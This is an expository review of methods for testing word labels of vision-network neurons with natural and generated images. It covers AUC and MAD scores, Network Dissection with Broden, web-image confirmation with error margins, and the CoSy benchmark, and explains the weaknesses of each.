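# Natural and generated images as test data for explanations of vision neurons

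## Testing a neuron's label with images

Neuron labelling is the attempt to describe in words what one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to. Such a network, or vision model, passes an image's pixels through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer produces an answer, such as the name of an object. A neuron is one unit of one layer. For labelling, it is a function that gives each image a number, called the neuron's activation on that image. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any such function as a unit to explain, including directions learned from many neurons at once, often called features.

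In many networks a neuron first produces a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image. Researchers usually average the grid to get a single activation, as Kopf, Bommer and colleagues do in *CoSy* (2024). Averaging can make a strong response to a small object in one corner look the same as a weak response to the whole picture. For example, a grid of 0, 0, 0 and 8 and a grid of four 2s both have an average of 2.

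Some neurons have an assigned meaning. Neuron 504 in the last layer of ResNet-18, a widely used network, stands for the class "coffee mug" because training raised its activation on photographs of coffee mugs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Neurons in the earlier, hidden layers have no assigned meaning, because training shapes them only by how much they help the final answer. A label is a proposed description of what such a neuron responds to, for example "striped" or "coffee mug". Many authors call it an explanation.

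### Proposing a label and testing it

To propose a label for a neuron, a researcher runs a large image collection, the probe dataset, through the network and looks for what the most strongly activating images have in common. This step is now mostly automated. Some programs compare the neuron's activations with human annotations of the images, others use a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and others ask a language model for a description. The resulting label is a guess, because several descriptions can fit the same images. For example, the twenty most strongly activating images may all show coffee mugs, but they may also all show handles, round rims and kitchen light.

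Testing checks whether a label holds for images that were not used to choose it. Oikarinen and colleagues view a label as an approximation, in words, of the function from image to activation, so it should tell a reader which images will activate the neuron strongly and which will not. They therefore want the test images to be separate from those used for labelling. Otherwise, a label can score well by fitting chance features of one image collection.

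Labels drawn from the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron can score very differently when tested with generated images. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied their method to such photographs for neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, and it produced two candidate labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They then had an image generator make new pictures of each and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the pictures activated the neuron. "Curly dense coat" scored 0.98 and "small round beards" scored 0.26.

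An auditor reads neuron labels to learn what a model's decisions depend on, and Ji and colleagues warn that wrong labels can cause people to misread those factors. If a neuron labeled "skis" actually responds to snow, the auditor will expect the model to handle skis in a shop window, where it may fail.

### Concept images, control images and two scores

This kind of test compares a neuron's activations on concept images, which represent the label, with its activations on control images. The controls are necessary because activations have no common scale. An average of 2.3 on pictures of mugs means little if the neuron also averages 2.3 on everything else. Kopf and colleagues compare the two sets with two scores that recur throughout the literature.

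AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen concept image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control image. To compute it, one pairs every concept image with every control image and takes the share of pairs in which the concept image has the higher activation. A score of 1 means that every concept image activates the neuron more than every control image does, and 0.5 is chance level. Below 0.5, the control images tend to activate the neuron more.

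MAD, the mean activation difference, measures how far apart the two sets lie:

MAD = (mean concept activation − mean control activation) / standard deviation of the control activations

Suppose that four control images have activations 0, 1, 1 and 2, and that three concept images have activations 1.5, 2.5 and 3. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one concept image and one control image. The activation of 1.5 is higher than three of the control activations, and 2.5 and 3 are each higher than all four. The concept image therefore has the higher activation in 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

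For MAD, the concept mean is 7/3, about 2.33, and the control mean is 1. The control activations differ from their mean by −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of controls, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.816. MAD is 1.333/0.816, or about 1.63, which means that the concept images' activations are on average about 1.63 control standard deviations above the control mean.

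Extreme values affect MAD more than AUC. If the highest concept activation were 30 instead of 3, the AUC would remain 11/12, because that image already has the higher activation in all its pairs, while MAD would jump to about 12.7. A single image can therefore produce a high MAD. Once AUC reaches 1, however, it can't distinguish a good label from a better one. MAD values from different papers may not be comparable, because Oikarinen and colleagues use the name for the plain difference between the means, which would be 1.33 with the original activations. They advise against relying on either score alone, since each fails at least one of two simple checks in which a correct label is made too narrow or too broad.

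Neither number identifies the cause of the difference. Suppose the three concept images show mugs on wooden tables and the four controls are landscapes. An AUC of 11/12 then supports "coffee mug", "wooden table" and "indoor scene" equally well. The table is a confound, meaning something other than the concept that both differs between concept and control images and can change the neuron's activation. A table that appears equally in both sets is not a confound, nor is a difference that leaves the activation unchanged.

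A matched control, an image from the same source with the same style and setting but without the concept, solves this problem. Here, the controls would show the same wooden tables without mugs. If the images with mugs still activated the neuron more strongly in 11 of 12 pairs, the tables could not be the reason.

### Why photographs seldom isolate a concept

Photograph collections are labelled with a fixed list of concepts, but a neuron's label may not be on that list. *Network Dissection*, which *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes as perhaps the first automated method for labelling vision neurons, can only propose concepts that annotators have already marked in images. It used one such collection, Broden, so every label it could propose had matching photographs. Later methods write labels as free text, and Kopf and colleagues report some, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns",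 for which no ready-made set of photographs exists.

A fixed list of labels can also leave out a better label for a neuron. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron for which a search that began with ImageNet class names first arrived at "pool table". Further search showed that "weightlifting" activated the neuron more strongly. A researcher could collect photographs by hand for each new label, but *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such collection as labour-intensive and often impractical. A single layer may hold hundreds of neurons, which adds to the work.

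Even when a concept is on the list, photographs of it usually include other things it tends to appear with. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of microwaves, which mostly appear in kitchens, near ovens, sinks and refrigerators. A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), gives counts for the 82,783 training photographs of COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. Cups appeared with a dining table in 3,186 photographs and without one in 3,140, while skis appeared with a person in 2,180 and without one in 29. The same happens with parts of a face. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that beards and mustaches often occur together.

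To separate cups from tables, a researcher could use only cup photographs without tables, or use photographs of tables without cups as matched controls. This is harder with skis, because filtering leaves 29 photographs, and the photographs that remain after filtering tend to be unusual in other ways. Singh and colleagues noticed that photographs of skateboards with people share similar viewpoints, while the few without people vary more. Using only the photographs without people would therefore remove one confound but introduce differences in viewpoint. Researchers can also match images only on things that have a category, and COCO-Stuff has 171 categories. A cup photograph without a table may still contain steam or a saucer.

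ImageNet gives each photograph only one class name, whatever else is in the frame. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated its validation photographs and found that 33.3% of them should have had more than one of the 1,000 class names. One photograph officially labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt and a window shade. The official label typically comes from the search query that retrieved the photograph, and it often does not name the most prominent object.

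A third is a low estimate of the share of images that show more than one thing. The annotators marked only objects that stand out at first sight and belong to one of the thousand classes, so they left out most of what makes up a background. Volkov and colleagues also judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, so a set of concept images taken straight from ImageNet may include some that do not show the concept.

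Words such as "red", "striped" or "fluffy" name properties, and an image can show a property only on an object, so better annotation would not solve the difficulty with these words. Nagarajan and Grauman (2018) observe in *Attributes as Operators* that people can think of a dog before deciding whether it is spotted or fluffy, but "fluffy" by itself has no obvious picture. Concept images for "striped" will show zebras, shirts or awnings, and a neuron that responds to them may be responding to animals or cloth rather than stripes. The images may also share a second property. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) give the example of a concept vector (a direction in a layer's activations computed from example images) labelled "striped" that also encodes "red".

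Showing a property on many different objects weakens its link with any one of them. But Nagarajan and Grauman consider it unrealistic to observe a property on every possible object, and they add that a property looks different on different objects, so an old church and an old shoe do not look old in the same way. If a neuron responds to fluffy dogs but not to fluffy pillows, the label "fluffy" may be wrong, or fluffiness may not be a single visual pattern that a neuron could detect.

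### Kinds of artificial image

A researcher can decide, at least in part, what an artificial image contains. The degree of control depends on how the image is made.

In feature visualization, a program alters an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) writes the goal as finding the image x that maximises L(x) − λR(x), where L(x) is the summed activation of the chosen neurons, R(x) is a penalty that restrains the optimisation, and λ is the penalty's weight. The resulting image can suggest a label, but it is poor material for testing one, because it activates the neuron by construction, it is made without using any label, and a person still has to decide what it shows.

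Researchers can generate test images by giving a text-to-image model a prompt that contains the label, for instance "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The model can produce as many pictures as they need. Kopf and colleagues built their CoSy benchmark on images of this kind. Since a prompt can contain any words, the test is no longer limited to the fixed list of names. However, any background, viewpoint and lighting that the prompt leaves out depend on the model's training, so a generated mug may well stand on a table. If the control images are ordinary photographs, the generator's style also distinguishes the two sets.

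An edited pair consists of a photograph and a copy that differs in one respect. Astolfi and colleagues had an image model remove the grass from a photograph of a golf ball and keep the rest as similar as possible. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that plans its own experiments, which may include changing the colour of a suit. If the edit completely removes the concept and changes nothing else, the original is the concept image and the copy is its matched control.

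Some labelling programs combine these sources. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a language-model agent separate tools for retrieving the photographs that activate the neuron most, generating images from text and editing images. The agent proposes a label, tests it on new images and revises it, for up to 25 rounds.

Drawn images come from a program that sets every factor. In Nicolson and colleagues' Elements dataset, each object in an image has a chosen colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position. *Show Me Examples* (2026) uses a simpler design, with one object per image and control over its shape, size, location and colour. Such a program cannot show red without a shape, but it can draw every shape in every colour equally often, so that red is not associated with any particular shape. Drawn images are less realistic than photographs, and they cover fewer concepts. For example,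 a program that draws striped triangles cannot draw "weightlifting".

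## Photographs sorted by concept: the Broden dataset and web image search

Photographs have an advantage as test images because most vision models were trained on them. A neuron's activations on photographs show how it behaves on the kind of image its model learned from, while its activation on a drawing may partly reflect the unfamiliar style. Researchers mainly find photographs of a concept by using a collection in which annotators have marked concepts, or by searching the web for the concept and downloading the results.

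### Broden and the overlap score

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five annotated image collections into one probe dataset, Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). The scene labels came from ADE, the object labels from ADE and Pascal-Context, the object-part labels from ADE and Pascal-Part, the material labels from OpenSurfaces, and the texture labels from the Describable Textures Dataset. They also labelled every pixel with one of eleven colour names.

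| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

A colour appears in 59,250 images on average, so Broden must hold at least that many. The concept counts in the table add up to 1,376, but Bau and colleagues report 1,197 concept tests per neuron. Annotators labelled objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

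The outlines, called masks, make it possible to check where in an image a neuron responds. Network Dissection therefore uses the neuron's full grid of activations instead of their average. For each neuron, it finds the threshold that the activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges each grid to the size of the mask and selects the region where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold. Finally, it compares the selected regions with the masks of each concept by intersection over union (IoU):

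IoU = pixels in both region and mask / pixels in region, mask or both

The intersection and union are each totals over all images that have at least one label of the same kind as the concept, such as an object label. Suppose the concept is "mug" and there are two such photographs. In the first, the neuron's region covers 20 pixels, the mug's mask covers 30, and they share 10, so 40 pixels lie in one or both. The second has a labeled bowl but no labeled mug, and the neuron's region covers 10 pixels. The IoU is 10 / (40 + 10), or 0.2. The first photograph alone would give 0.25, so activity away from mugs lowers the score.

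Network Dissection accepts a label if the IoU exceeds 0.04 and picks the highest-scoring concept if several qualify. This cut-off is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. But a much stricter one would exclude widespread concepts, because the selected regions make up only about 0.5% of the collection. A colour that covers 10% of all pixels therefore cannot score above about 0.05, even if every selected pixel has that colour.

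With more than a thousand concepts and such a low cut-off, a neuron might match a concept by luck. If luck explained the labels, random mixtures of neurons should match about as many concepts as the neurons themselves. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with 256 random mixtures of the same neurons. The mixtures carried exactly the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts.

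Bau and colleagues also showed online raters 15 image patches that strongly activated a neuron and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They compared Network Dissection's labels with descriptions written by people, using neurons for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, where neurons respond to simple colours and patterns, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden had fitting names for only a minority of these neurons.

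Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score poorly if it responds to something missing from Broden. Network Dissection may also label the neuron with a concept that overlaps with the missing one. In one case, human annotators wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection chose "crosswalk". The IoU does not show which label is right in such cases, because Network Dissection uses the same photographs and the same score to choose the label and to rate it.

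### One model, two probe datasets

The collections inside Broden differ in what they show. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much this affects explanations. They explained the same network, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 photographs from Broden's ADE20K collection and once with 10,103 from its Pascal collection. Both sets have labels for objects and parts.

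Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons with each set, and for 60 of the neurons the two sets gave very different labels. Of the five examples in the table below, they count the first two pairs of labels as the same or similar and the other three as very different.

| Neuron | Label from ADE20K (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
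| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

A neuron can respond to more than one concept, so "pool table" and "horse" might both be right for neuron 239. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a neuron's score for the label from the other dataset was usually below the 0.04 cut-off. The higher of two scores doesn't identify the better label either, because the highest possible IoU depends on how many pixels of a collection show the concept, as in the example of the widespread colour, and this number differs between ADE20K and Pascal.

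Explanations of the network's answers also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues produced these explanations by fitting a simple model that predicts the network's answer from the concepts marked in a photograph. With ADE20K, the concepts that counted most towards "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. For "corn field", the concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20K, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

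In the third comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset and compared the two versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was below 0.1, and for "rock" it was −0.024. Yet the vectors detected their concepts well within their own dataset, with average AUCs of 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal. A vector can therefore detect a concept well in one dataset and still point in a different direction from the vector computed for the same concept from another.

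Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mix of photographs is the cause. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, which for this scene classifier probably means ADE20K. However, a dataset with similar general content may still have too few examples of some concepts, and researchers often choose a dataset simply because it has concept labels.

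### Confirming labels with web images

A search engine can supply new photographs for almost any label. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used one to test labels for the 64 neurons in a network's last hidden layer. The network had learned from ADE20K photographs to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as "bathroom" and "street".

The labels came from Concept Induction, a form of automated reasoning that looks for a description that fits one set of examples and not another. For each neuron, the first set held the photographs that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the second held those that activated it to at most 20%. A program searched a hierarchy of about two million classes, derived from Wikipedia, for the description that sorted the most photographs correctly. For neuron 1, "crosswalk" sorted 99.4% of them correctly.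 The program used only the objects that annotators had marked in each photograph, so a feature that nobody had marked could not lead to a label.

To test a label, Dalal and colleagues searched for it on Google Images and downloaded the first suitable results as their concept images, which they call target images. They used 80% of these images for a first check and confirmed the label if at least 80% of the images in that check activated the neuron. The search for "crosswalk" gave 233 images. Of the 186 in the first check, 165 (88.7%) activated neuron 1, so they confirmed the label.

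The remaining 20% went into a Mann-Whitney U test, with the images retrieved for other labels as controls. The test ranks all the images by activation and checks whether one group tends to rank higher than chance would explain. Its statistic U, divided by the number of concept–control pairs, is the AUC. The 47 remaining crosswalk images had a mean activation of 4.17, against 0.67 for the controls, a highly significant difference.

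Dalal and colleagues confirmed labels for 20 neurons, and all but "building" passed the statistical test. A weak label can still pass. "Slope" did so with p = 0.02, but its z-score of −2.03 with 35 concept images corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.60.

Control images also often activated the confirmed neurons. The share of control images that did so ranged from 16% for "open fireplace, coffee table" to 85% for "central reservation", the strip that divides the two sides of a road. The first check does not use this share, so a neuron that responded to every image would pass.

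The threshold for counting a neuron as activated also matters. According to the table captions, an image must reach 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the numbers do not fit that definition. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gives neuron 1's maximum as 10.90, which would make the threshold 8.72. It reports that 43 of the 47 crosswalk images reached the threshold, yet the median activation of those images is 4.13. A later paper from the group lists the same percentages under "above zero". A confirmed label thus means that at least 80% of the concept images produced some positive activation, however small.

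### Error margins

The later paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), deals with the control images. Its aim is to infer what an image shows from a neuron's activation, which works poorly if most other images activate the neuron too. It defines a label's error margin as the share of control images that activate the neuron above a given threshold. For "central reservation", the error margin is 85.0% at a threshold of zero, 58.0% at 20% of the neuron's maximum activation, 19.7% at 40% and 2.9% at 60%.

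Raising the threshold also excludes images of the concept, and the paper gives the activation rates for these images only at a threshold of zero. At 40% of neuron 1's maximum activation (4.36), the error margin for "crosswalk" is only 1.5%, but the median crosswalk image reached 4.13, so at least half of the crosswalk images would fall below the threshold.

Requiring several neurons to activate together excludes a larger share of the control images than of the images showing the concept. Neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", activated on 99.4% of skyscraper images and 54.9% of the controls. All four neurons in the skyscraper group activated together on 80.6% of skyscraper images and 13.1% of the controls.

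Dalal and colleagues then checked whether error margins from web images hold for ADE20K photographs. They found ADE20K's annotations too incomplete for this, so they paid online workers to add missing concept labels to 1,050 randomly chosen images. At the 20% threshold, the share of control images that activated the neuron or group was lower on ADE20K than on web images for 28 of the 33 concepts. At the 40% threshold, it was lower for only 18.

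Some increases were large. For "buffet", the share at the 20% threshold rose from 12.4% to 25.8%. For "crosswalk" at 40%, it rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, even though Dalal and colleagues list this margin as confirmed by their statistical test. An error margin measured on web images is therefore a rough guide to the error on other photographs, which can be higher.

The name "error margin" is also easy to misread. The 12.4% margin for "buffet" is the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron, but Dalal and colleagues write that it means at most about 12.4% of detections are wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and that all 10 activate the neuron. If 12.4% of the other 990, or about 123, also activate it, then 123 of 133 detections, or 92%, are wrong. The share of wrong detections depends on how common the concept is, which the margin does not take into account.

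### Recent uses and the case for photographs

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and photographs from SUN2012, another annotated scene collection. They downloaded up to 100 images per label from the web and confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 of which passed the statistical test. The share of control images that activated a confirmed neuron was again high, from 23% for "crosswalk" to 78% for "fence". For "cars", 97.5% of concept images and 72.8% of controls activated the neuron, and the difference in activation was not significant.

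Annotated or sorted collections are still used, though not always with masks drawn by people. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) assigns labels with ImageNet photographs and computes its scores with a model that matches images to text. It also includes a case study on images of skin lesions.

In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) provide some direct evidence for preferring photographs. They retrained the SUN2012 network and confirmed labels for 25 neurons. They then generated two counterparts to each of 793 test photographs, one from a prompt that named the scene and its annotated objects, and the other from a similar prompt plus the photograph itself. Of the 25 neurons, 16 had a lower average activation on the images generated from a prompt alone than on the photographs, and 21 had a lower average activation on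 the images generated from a prompt and a photograph.

When they looked only at cases in which the photograph contained the neuron's concept, the photograph activated the neuron more than the first kind of counterpart in 66% of cases and more than the second kind in 74%. Another comparison gave 96% and 92%, but it used only neurons that the photograph had activated strongly, and almost any second image would activate such neurons less. Moderate JPEG compression and mild blurring of the photographs did not reproduce the full pattern, so lower image quality alone probably does not explain it.

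These results suggest that testing with generated images can underestimate how strongly a neuron responds to its concept. But part of the drop could occur because an object listed in the prompt is missing from the generated image or smaller than in the photograph.

### What the photographs leave uncontrolled

Annotators' mistakes in the masks can lower the score of a correct label. Suppose the second photograph in the IoU example did contain a mug, exactly where the neuron responded, but the annotator missed it. Marking the mug would raise the shared pixels from 10 to 20 and the IoU from 0.2 to 0.4, so the omission halves the score. ADE20K, one of Broden's sources, needed re-annotation, which suggests that such gaps are common enough to matter.

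Masks give some protection against objects that appear together. If a neuron responds to the table beside a mug, the region where it responds falls outside the mug's mask, and the score for "mug" drops. However, a mask shows only where the neuron responds. Each position in the grid depends on a wider area of the image, so a neuron may respond at the mug only when there is a table under it. And if only one of two neighbouring things has a mask, the neuron gets the label of that one. This may be why neuron 435 got "runway" from one collection and "airplane" from the other. Scene and texture labels don't offer this protection, because they cover the whole image.

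Web images come without masks, so anything in the picture can affect the result. Dalal and colleagues also tested labels generated with GPT-4, a language model, from the same annotations. The GPT-4 label for neuron 1 was "street scene", and 92.1% of the images for that label activated the neuron, against 29.9% of the controls. For "crosswalk", the figures were 88.7% and 28.9%. Both labels passed, with little in the results to favor one over the other. The controls for "crosswalk" included pictures of teapots and shower stalls, so any neuron that responds to streets could pass the test. Matched controls would be street photographs without crosswalks.

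The keyword also determines whether an image counts as a concept image or a control. The control images that activated neuron 1 included results for "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant". If one of these shows a crosswalk, it counts against a label that it supports. One image found with "crosswalk" showed mostly sky and a sign, but still counted as a concept image.

A test that uses the first hundred or two search results for a concept covers only the pictures the search engine ranks highest. Many of these come from shops and stock-photo agencies, which favour a single object, even lighting and a plain background. Style can distort the test when it varies with the keyword. If "teapot" mostly returns products on white and "skyscraper" mostly returns city views, a neuron that responds to white backgrounds can be mistaken for a teapot neuron. A style shared by all web images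 would do little harm, since the controls come from the same search engine.

A web search can also return images that are not photographs. Dalal and colleagues looked at crosswalk images that had not activated neuron 1 and found that most were computer-generated.

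## Generated images as test data: the CoSy benchmark

CoSy (Concept Synthesis) is a benchmark that Kopf and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. All of its concept images come from a text-to-image model, whereas a web search may return a few computer-generated images among the photographs.

Before CoSy, most labelling methods came with their own tests, which made their results hard to compare. Some researchers compared labels with people's descriptions of the images that activate a neuron most, but Kopf and colleagues object that these images may not represent the neuron's overall behaviour. Others tested only output neurons, whose meanings are known from the class names. CoSy applies the same test to every method and works for neurons in any layer. Zaigrajew and colleagues used it to evaluate LINE in 2026. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via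 Steering* (2026) uses a related score, which averages a feature's activation over images generated from its label.

### Procedure

To test the label "coffee mug", CoSy first inserts it into a prompt template, giving "realistic photo of a close up of coffee mug". The image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) makes 50 images from this prompt. CoSy then runs the images through the network and records the neuron's activation on each, averaged over image positions. It does the same with the control images, which are validation photographs from the dataset the network was trained on. ImageNet has 50,000 of these, 50 from each class.

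Finally, CoSy computes AUC and MAD from the two sets of activations. With 50 concept images and 50,000 controls, the AUC is based on 2.5 million pairs. Kopf and colleagues took about 12 minutes to generate the images for three labels on three graphics processors. At that rate, generating the images to compare three labelling methods on 50 neurons would take about ten hours.

The concept images are generated close-ups, while the controls are photographs of all kinds, so a high score could come from the generator's style or the framing. CoSy has no matched controls to rule this out. Instead, Kopf and colleagues ran several checks on the generated images and how neurons respond to them.

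### Similarity to photographs

For the first check, Kopf and colleagues used concepts that do have photographs. They picked 50 ImageNet classes at random and generated 50 images per class with each of five prompts and two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade. They used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to compare the generated images with photographs of the same class. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, and images with similar content tend to get vectors with high cosine similarity. They repeated the experiment with 50 classes from Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

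The table gives the average similarities for SDXL.

| Prompt | ImageNet: generated images and photographs | ImageNet: among generated images | Places365: generated images and photographs | Places365: among generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a [label] | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| a painting of [label] | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| photo of [label] | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| realistic photo of [label] | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
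| realistic photo of a close up of [label] | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

"A painting of" gave the least similar images for both collections. The close-up prompt gave the most similar images for ImageNet, and the plain "photo of" did so for Places365. This is plausible, since most ImageNet classes are objects, while a close-up of a scene such as a bathroom may show only a tap. Kopf and colleagues therefore used the close-up prompt for the ImageNet networks and "photo of" for the Places365 networks.

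However, each winning prompt leads by only 0.01, and the similarities have standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.09. Two other measures of image similarity don't support the close-up prompt for ImageNet either. All four prompts other than the painting score the same on one, and "photo of" scores slightly better on the other. The evidence against paintings is clear, but there is little evidence for choosing any one of the other prompts.

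The choice of generator has somewhat more support. With Stable Cascade, the four prompts other than the painting all reached 0.69 on ImageNet, slightly less than with SDXL. Stable Cascade's images of a class were also more alike, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.94. Kopf and colleagues want some variety because real examples of a concept vary too. They used SDXL for the rest of their experiments.

Even SDXL's close-ups resemble one another (0.89) much more than they resemble photographs of the same class (0.72). The close-ups may vary less than the photographs do, for example if most of the mugs are white and seen from the front, or they may share something photographs lack, such as a glossy finish. Distinguishing these explanations would require the average similarity among the photographs, which Kopf and colleagues do not report.

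The two reported figures set a lower limit on the average similarity among the photographs. The average similarity between two sets of images cannot exceed the square root of the product of the averages within each set, so the photographs' average must be at least about 0.72² / 0.89 = 0.58. If it were close to 0.58, the lower variety of the generated images would explain the whole gap. The further it is above 0.58, the more the generated images must differ from photographs in some consistent way.

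Astolfi and colleagues also warn that generated concept images may contain visual artifacts and often lack the variety of real ones. Low variety can make a label look better than it is. If every generated mug is white, a neuron that responds only to white mugs will score as well on "coffee mug" as one that responds to all mugs.

### Activations for true and random labels

Images with similar CLIP embeddings may still activate a neuron differently. Kopf and colleagues therefore tested 50 output neurons in each of four networks trained on ImageNet, comparing each neuron's activations on generated images of its own class with those on photographs of that class. The generated images activated the neurons slightly more in all four networks, but the difference was small compared with its variation between classes. For neuron 504 of ResNet-18, the "coffee mug" neuron, the activations on the two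 kinds of image largely overlapped.

Sen Sarma and colleagues found the opposite for hidden neurons, most of which responded less to generated versions of scene photographs than to the photographs themselves. Framing may explain part of this disagreement, because the object fills the picture in a close-up but may be small or missing in a generated scene.

Scoring wrong labels tests the generator's influence more directly. If generated images raised activations regardless of what they showed, a random label would also score above 0.5. Kopf and colleagues scored the correct class name and a random one for 50 output neurons in each network. The table shows the averages, with standard deviations for AUC.

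| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.21 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.44 ± 0.22 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 0.48 ± 0.23 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.22 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

Random labels scored slightly below 0.5 on average, so the generator's style alone does not seem to raise these neurons' activations. The result held in a second run, in which Kopf and colleagues removed photographs of the neuron's own class from the controls and random labels averaged 0.49 to 0.52.

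But individual random labels often scored far from 0.5. If their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22, about 9% of them score above 0.8.

The spread is this wide because the 50 images of a label tend to activate a neuron to a similar degree, so they are not 50 independent tests. If they were as varied as the controls, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about √(1/(12 × 50)), or 0.04. If all 50 had the same activation, the AUC would be that activation's rank among the controls, and the standard deviation would be about √(1/12), or 0.29. The observed values, 0.21 to 0.23, are much closer to 0.29, so making 500 images per label instead of 50 would probably not narrow the spread much. The generator is not the only cause, since photographs of a single class would also tend to produce similar activations.

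A score of 0.8 is therefore fairly weak evidence for a single label. But averages over 50 random labels vary by only about 0.03, so an average of 0.8 over 50 neurons is strong evidence that a labelling method does better than chance. CoSy is better suited to comparing methods than to deciding whether a particular neuron responds to coffee mugs.

The true labels' scores of 0.98 and 0.99 are for output neurons, which are an easy case because they have an assigned meaning. The scores mainly show that the networks recognise SDXL's pictures of ImageNet classes. A hidden neuron may respond to several things, or to something without a name.

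Random labels are also easy to reject, since two classes drawn from 1,000 seldom have much in common. A harder test for the "coffee mug" neuron would use related labels such as "teacup" or "kitchen table". A labelling method is more likely to propose one of these than "submarine", but Kopf and colleagues did not test any.

Tests on output neurons also cannot show whether hidden neurons respond to the generator's style. An output neuron has to recognise its class in many settings, so training discourages it from depending on a blurred background, but training does not directly discourage a hidden neuron from doing so. If a hidden neuron did respond to blurred backgrounds, almost any label would score well with the close-up prompt. Scoring random labels on the same neuron would reveal this.

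The table also suggests that a correct label can score poorly. ResNet18's 50 correct labels have an average AUC of 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Since no AUC can exceed 1, at least one of those labels must have scored below about 0.7. This could happen if the generator misunderstands a class name such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

Kopf and colleagues also checked whether the scores depend on the image generator's random seed. They generated images for six ImageNet classes with ten seeds each and scored the matching output neurons of ResNet18. The AUC averaged 0.9984 and ranged from 0.9919 for "beer bottle" to 1.0000 for "hard disc". The largest standard deviation across seeds was 0.0038, also for "beer bottle".

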